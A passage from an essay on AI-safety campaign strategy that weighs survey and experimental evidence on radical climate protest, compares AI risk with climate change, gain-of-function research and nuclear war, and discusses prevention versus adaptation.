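Most of that increase probably had another cause. According to Social Change Lab's figures, a one-point rise in awareness of Just Stop Oil went with a rise of 0.09 points in support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which would account for

0.21 × 0.09 ≈ 0.02 points

of extra support, about a third of the actual rise of 0.06. The COP27 climate conference took place during the same fortnight and filled the news.

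The researchers also did not randomly assign people to hear about the protest. Following climate news closely may have led people both to notice Just Stop Oil and to warm to Friends of the Earth. The researchers later wrote in the Big Issue that awareness of the protest "made people more likely" to support Friends of the Earth, but a survey of this kind cannot show that awareness caused the support.

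Awareness of Just Stop Oil was not linked to greater support for climate policies. There was weak evidence that support for these policies fell among people who already had a less favourable view of Friends of the Earth and rose among its admirers. If so, the protest won the charity some goodwill but slightly deepened the division that de Simone wants to avoid.

In the largest experiment, reported in the preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, 8,001 French citizens read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax. They did not increase support for a more moderate group.

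Other studies found less harm. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes experiments with 178 Australian students and 511 Britons, in which disruptive protest put people off the activists without reducing support for the wider movement. But samples of that size could easily miss a small loss of support. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) combines surveys with an analysis of news coverage. The researchers conclude that Just Stop Oil did not turn the British public against cutting emissions to net zero and that it pushed politicians to talk about new oil and gas licences. They find its effect on support for the climate movement "more ambiguous".

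Nearly all of these studies find that extreme tactics make the people who use them unpopular. Any benefit to moderates is small and may not exist outside a few settings. Leicht points out that moderates benefit only if the public sees them as clearly separate from the radicals. People could tell Friends of the Earth from Just Stop Oil, because Friends of the Earth had campaigned in Britain for half a century and 92% of those surveyed after the M25 protest said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. AI groups have less reason to expect a benefit than Friends of the Earth did, because few people could say how PauseAI differs from the Center for AI Safety, and opponents will be happy to treat them as one group.

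### Whether to mention climate change at all

A campaigner who doesn't want a movement like the climate movement might still use climate change to explain the danger from AI. The comparison can be honest, because in both cases experts say that a harm that is not yet obvious will come if people continue as they are. But it is honest only if the campaigner adds that experts agree much less about AI and doesn't imply that climate change is expected to end humanity.

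The comparison will probably persuade the left more than the right. Some people who worry about AI fear that comparing it to climate change would make caution about AI look like a left-wing cause, which conservatives would then reject without considering it. YouGov's table partly supports this fear. A Democrat told that AI is like climate change will probably think of a threat to human survival, but only one in eight Republicans counts climate change among the most likely causes of extinction.

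Comparing AI risk with climate change may backfire even with sympathetic listeners. Those who think climate change is more urgent may see AI risk as competing with it for money and attention. Others, who think climate change is terrible but will not kill everyone, may conclude that humanity would survive the danger from AI too.

Some prefer to compare AI labs with laboratories that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Scientists there also create the hazard themselves, promise benefits to society and can't guarantee containment. In one respect this comparison fits AI better than climate change does, because warming is an unintended by-product of burning fuel. But like climate change, such research is politically divisive in the United States, where the parties have fought over whether it caused the covid pandemic.

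Nuclear war looks like the safest comparison for a politically mixed audience. More people in the poll named it as a cause of extinction than anything else, and Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to name it. The poll suggests that the Center for AI Safety avoided an unnecessary quarrel with conservatives by leaving climate change out of its 2023 statement. It doesn't show that comparing AI to nuclear war changes anyone's mind about AI.

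### Prevention and adaptation

*Notes from the other existential risk* contains a lesson about adaptation, which means preparing for warming with measures such as sea walls and drought-resistant crops. For years many climate campaigners refused to discuss it because they thought doing so would sound like giving up on cutting emissions. In 1992 Al Gore called the belief that people can adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness". He had changed his mind by 2008, but adaptation started late in many of the places that needed it most and is still underfunded.

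The campaigner suspects that people in AI safety are making the same mistake by concentrating on stopping dangerous systems from being built. Researchers at GovAI, an institute that studies AI policy, have argued that prevention gets harder as more developers learn to build advanced AI. They want societies to prepare for such systems as well. For example, hospitals and power companies could strengthen their computers against AI-assisted attacks, and health agencies could get better at detecting new viruses.

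To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that somebody uses AI to release a dangerous virus, and a 50% chance that an outbreak then becomes a catastrophe, so the risk of catastrophe is 10%. Halving either number lowers that risk to 5%, and halving both lowers it to 2.5%. It therefore makes sense to do both, though the second step removes only half as much risk as the first. Prevention and adaptation compete for money to that extent, and it was reasonable for campaigners to worry about it.

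Climate campaigners had reason to fear that oil companies would praise adaptation to avoid limits on emissions. AI companies could similarly urge governments to prepare for powerful systems instead of restricting them. A government can guard against this by paying for preparation without accepting it as a substitute for rules.

Preparation helps most against misuse and smaller accidents, because people would survive them and could then improve their defences, as a city builds a higher sea wall after a flood. It helps much less against the loss of control that Yudkowsky and Hinton fear most.
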